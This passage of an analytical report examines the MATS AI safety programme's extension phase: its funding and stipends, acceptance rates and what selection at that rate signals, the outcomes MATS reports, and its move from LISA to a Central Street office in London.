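MATS probably took over the funding with the cohort 8 extension, which began around September 2025. In December 2025, however, MATS was still telling scholars on its FAQ page to raise money midway through the main programme for housing, daily expenses and office space. The same page gave the dates of two cohorts as if both were current, so MATS may not have updated that answer.

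Some research money was already going through MATS before then. Open Philanthropy recommended $660,000 to MATS in December 2024 for cohort 7's research expenses, according to *MATS Research — AI Safety Research Expenses* (2024) by Good Ventures, a foundation that funds many of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends. Open Philanthropy also lists two 2025 grants, totalling $2,321,550, for the same cohort's projects. These grants may have covered only the main programme, so they don't establish when the change happened. But they show that a funder gave MATS a large sum for a whole cohort's research, whereas scholars in the 2024 extension had mostly applied for grants individually.

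For scholars who continue after the autumn 2026 programme, MATS (2026) advertises a stipend of $7,680 a month and another $8,000 a month for computing power. Over six months, that is $46,080 in stipend and $48,000 for computing. The main programme pays a stipend of $5,000 a month but also covers housing and meals, so extension scholars presumably pay their rent out of the difference.

The stipend alone is higher than four of the six monthly amounts the Long-Term Future Fund gave scholars for the 2024 extension, and some of those grants may have had to cover compute as well. MATS also advertises a single rate, which should end the large differences between scholars' incomes.

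A cohort of 80 would cost about $7.5 million over six months if everyone used the whole compute budget, not counting staff or offices. MATS now has to raise that money. Scholars no longer risk losing a place because a small fund is short of cash, and the extension can outlast the Long-Term Future Fund. But a bad fundraising year for MATS would now affect every scholar at once.

### Nearly everyone applies, and most get in

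In the call for cohort 9, MATS reported that 75 of the 98 researchers in its previous programme were continuing for six months. That was cohort 8, the first under the new criteria. Compared with the two earlier extensions for which MATS published full figures, a much larger share of the cohort stayed on:

| Extension | Scholars in the main programme | Applied | Continued | Acceptance rate among applicants | Share of the whole cohort |
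|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 (2023) | 60 | 33 | 25 | 76% | 42% |
| 5.1 (2024) | 63 | 50 | 36 | 72% | 57% |
| 8.1 (2025) | 98 | About 94 (estimate) | 75 | About 80% | 77% |

The estimate in the last row combines two of MATS's figures. MATS puts the acceptance rate in recent cohorts at roughly 80%, and 75 is 80% of about 94. The rounder figures in MATS's publicity give a similar result. If 80% of applicants get in and 75% of all scholars continue, about 94% of scholars must have applied.

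The acceptance rate has barely changed since 2023, while the share of scholars who apply has risen from just over half to nearly all. The most likely explanation is funding. Under the old rules, scholars who saw little chance of a grant had little reason to apply, but applying now takes almost no effort.

MATS has since described the rate more loosely. It wrote in its autumn 2026 call that "over 80% of fellows receive an extension", and its home page, *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, has similar wording. Taken literally, this means over 80% of the whole cohort, which would be a further rise from 77%. It could also be the old figure for applicants with the words "who applied" left out.

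### What selection at this rate can do

In July 2026 MATS advertised for two people to help run the extension from London. MATS's *Program Manager* (2026) puts recent extension cohorts at 70 to 80 people, "selected from the strongest main-program fellows".

Calling extension scholars the "strongest" is a stretch. If three quarters of a cohort continue, a place in the extension indicates at most that a scholar was not in the bottom quarter, and even that assumes MATS can rank people perfectly. Initial admission is more selective. In the winter of 2023-24, MATS admitted 63 of 429 applicants, or about 15%. Extension scholars may well be strong compared with all MATS applicants, but their selection for the extension adds little evidence of that.

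The decision can still stop a project that has clearly stalled or that the mentor doesn't want to continue. A lenient cut-off also makes sense when the measurements are poor. Mentors in earlier cohorts endorsed nearly everyone, and the plan grades were noisy, so a strict cut-off would have rejected many good scholars by accident. By accepting 80%, MATS makes fewer of those mistakes but funds more projects that fail, at up to $94,000 each for six months.

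Double-blind review should reduce favouritism, which is a risk in a small field where alumni have graded the plans of people they might soon work with. But the review is probably not fully blind, because a reviewer who knows the mentors can often guess from the topic which stream a plan came from. The plan is also only a proposal, written about halfway through the main programme.

MATS has also lost an outside opinion on its scholars. The Long-Term Future Fund sometimes rejected applications for reasons unrelated to the scholar, but scholars at least had to persuade someone who didn't work for MATS.

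Scholars who want to stay longer go through a second selection. The programme managers' duties include running the applications for "further extensions", and the advertisement describes each extension cohort as lasting six months, so "6 to 12 months" seems to mean six months at first and more for some. The second selection could be more informative than the first, since reviewers would have half a year of fairly independent work to assess. MATS doesn't publish how many scholars get the extra time or how it chooses them.

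It's also unclear whether the acceptance rate can stay this high as the programme grows. If 75% to 80% of the 120 scholars planned for summer 2026 continue, the extension will have 90 to 96 people. To keep it at 80, MATS would have to accept only two thirds of the scholars.

### The results MATS reports

In the same advertisement, MATS writes that scholars who finish the extension have usually published a paper at a major machine-learning conference and lined up their next career step. That step may be a safety job at a leading AI company, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute) or a smaller research organisation. It may also be an academic position, independent funding, a new organisation or "further research".

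MATS wrote this description to attract staff, and it doesn't specify a cohort or include survey results or percentages. The next steps it lists cover nearly everyone who isn't out of work. If the description is accurate, outcomes are still clearly better than after the 2024 extension, when perhaps half of the scholars had a peer-reviewed paper and three of the 18 who replied had no paid work. An improvement would not be surprising, since scholars now have at least two more months and don't have to spend part of the main programme applying for grants.

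The claim about papers is hard to meet for a scholar who stays only six months. ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences, usually takes submissions in late September and announces its decisions in January. A scholar whose extension starts in early September has about three weeks to finish a paper for it. ICML, the next large conference, announces its decisions in the spring, after a six-month extension has ended. A twelve-month extension makes the timing much easier.

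MATS reports that 75% of all its alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security, but that figure includes people who never did an extension. Measuring the extension's own effect has become harder since 2024. Only 23 members of cohort 8 did not continue, and if the estimate above is right, MATS had turned down most of them. They would make a poor comparison group for the 75 who stayed.

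### From LISA to Central Street

In February 2025 the extension was still at LISA. Advertising for a chief executive, LISA listed it among the programmes in its office at Old Street, on the northern edge of the City of London. The others were:

- ARENA, the engineering bootcamp
- LASR Labs (London AI Safety Research Labs), where small teams write a research paper together
- Pivotal Research, which runs a research fellowship
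- the PIBBSS Fellowship, which brings people from other disciplines into AI safety
- Catalyze Impact, which helps people to start AI safety organisations

Apollo Research and BlueDot Impact were resident organisations, and the office also housed individual researchers with ties to more than 50 other organisations and universities.

By April 2026 MATS had its own office. Its *Community Manager (London)* (2026) gives the place of work as "our Central Street, London office". Three months later, its *Office Manager (London)* (2026) named Fora, a co-working company, as the space's provider. Fora handles maintenance and helps with the Wi-Fi, while MATS's office manager looks after key cards, meeting rooms, furniture and catering.

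There is no clear public record of when or why MATS moved. In autumn 2025 it was recruiting research managers for "our office in Old Street, London", according to MATS's *Research Manager (Berkeley, London)*. That could equally mean LISA or Central Street, which is just off Old Street. Lack of space may have prompted the move, as the extension had doubled in size since 2024 and LISA was filling up with other programmes, but this is a guess.

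MATS and LISA still have ties after the move. Besides Ryan Kidd, LISA's board includes Connor Campbell, the chair of BlueDot Impact. MATS lists Campbell on its own people page. Some extension scholars may also still have desks at LISA, because MATS lets them work from "other approved research locations" as well as its own offices. In August 2026, LASR Labs described LISA as a hub for researchers from organisations "such as" Apollo, ARENA, Pivotal, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) and Tarbell, which supports journalism about AI. The list omits MATS, but it gives only examples.

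LISA is also preparing to move. It has agreed to rent 82,000 square feet on six floors of a new building at King's Cross and plans to move in during 2027, according to La Vie Zine's *AI Safety Nonprofit Takes 82K SF At BlackRock's King's Cross Campus* (2026), apparently a repost from the property news site Bisnow. LISA's chief executive, Krzysztof Bar, said that it had already outgrown its current space and that the new one would have room for organisations "that do not exist yet". The space is nearly as large as the 89,000 square feet that OpenAI agreed to take in the same area earlier in 2026. The article does not indicate whether MATS will have a place there.

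### London in the main programme

MATS used to send nearly everyone to Berkeley for the main programme and then, by default, to London for the extension. It now runs both phases in both cities. Most scholars still do the main programme in Berkeley, and those who choose London usually want to be near their mentor or prefer to stay in Britain. MATS provides housing in Berkeley and a housing stipend in London. It held its first London symposium in 2026.

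The 2024 extension had two staff in London. By November 2026, MATS listed eight research managers there, along with an extension manager, a community manager, and operations and communications staff.

London is also a fallback for scholars who can't get an American visa, but only if they have British or Irish citizenship or some other way to stay in Britain. MATS arranges J-1 exchange visitor visas for Berkeley but offers no visa support for London. Such support is evidently possible for a programme like this, because LASR Labs provides it to its own participants through a British scheme called Government Authorised Exchange.

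Visa rules were once one of London's main advantages. But if Britain still limits independent researchers to six months, that is just long enough for the shortest extension MATS now offers, and anyone staying a full year would need another visa. MATS also no longer calls London the default. Extension scholars can now choose Berkeley, London or remote work, and MATS doesn't publish how many choose each.

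### Mentors, employers and neighbours

MATS's mentors include researchers from AISI, Google DeepMind and Apollo, and all three organisations have hired MATS alumni. A scholar in London can therefore spend the summer working for a mentor at one of them and apply for a job there in the spring.

Several people have had more than one role in this arrangement. Marius Hobbhahn was a MATS scholar in the winter of 2022-23, went on to run Apollo, and now mentors for MATS. A scholar he mentored in cohort 8 and its extension is now a research manager in the London office. Arthur Conmy, another former scholar, has his own stream and interviews people from Neel Nanda's research sprints whom Nanda doesn't have room for. Joseph Bloom, whom Nanda mentored in cohort 5, is head of model transparency at AISI. MATS's extension manager in London used to work on AISI's alignment team.

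MATS and LASR Labs are connected mostly through shared people. LASR also draws its supervisors from AISI, Google DeepMind and Apollo, and past supervisors include Callum McDougall, formerly of ARENA and now at Google DeepMind. LASR puts participants in teams of three or four, each of which must submit a paper within 13 weeks, while MATS gives each scholar more of an individual project. LASR recommends MATS to its applicants as a similar programme, but they will have to choose between the two in early 2027, because LASR's next round runs from 11 January to 9 April, almost exactly when MATS holds its winter programme.

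Kidd is an adviser to Pivotal. ARENA, the extension's neighbour since 2023, has stayed at LISA.

When the extension was at LISA, scholars met people from these organisations over lunch. At Central Street, MATS has to arrange more of those meetings. It had already held an evening of talks in London in the summer of 2025, where past and present scholars presented work on subjects such as monitoring a model's written reasoning. In April 2026 it advertised for its first community manager in the city. Besides looking after scholars' wellbeing and running board-game nights, the job involves building closer relationships with other AI safety organisations and helping scholars collaborate with them.
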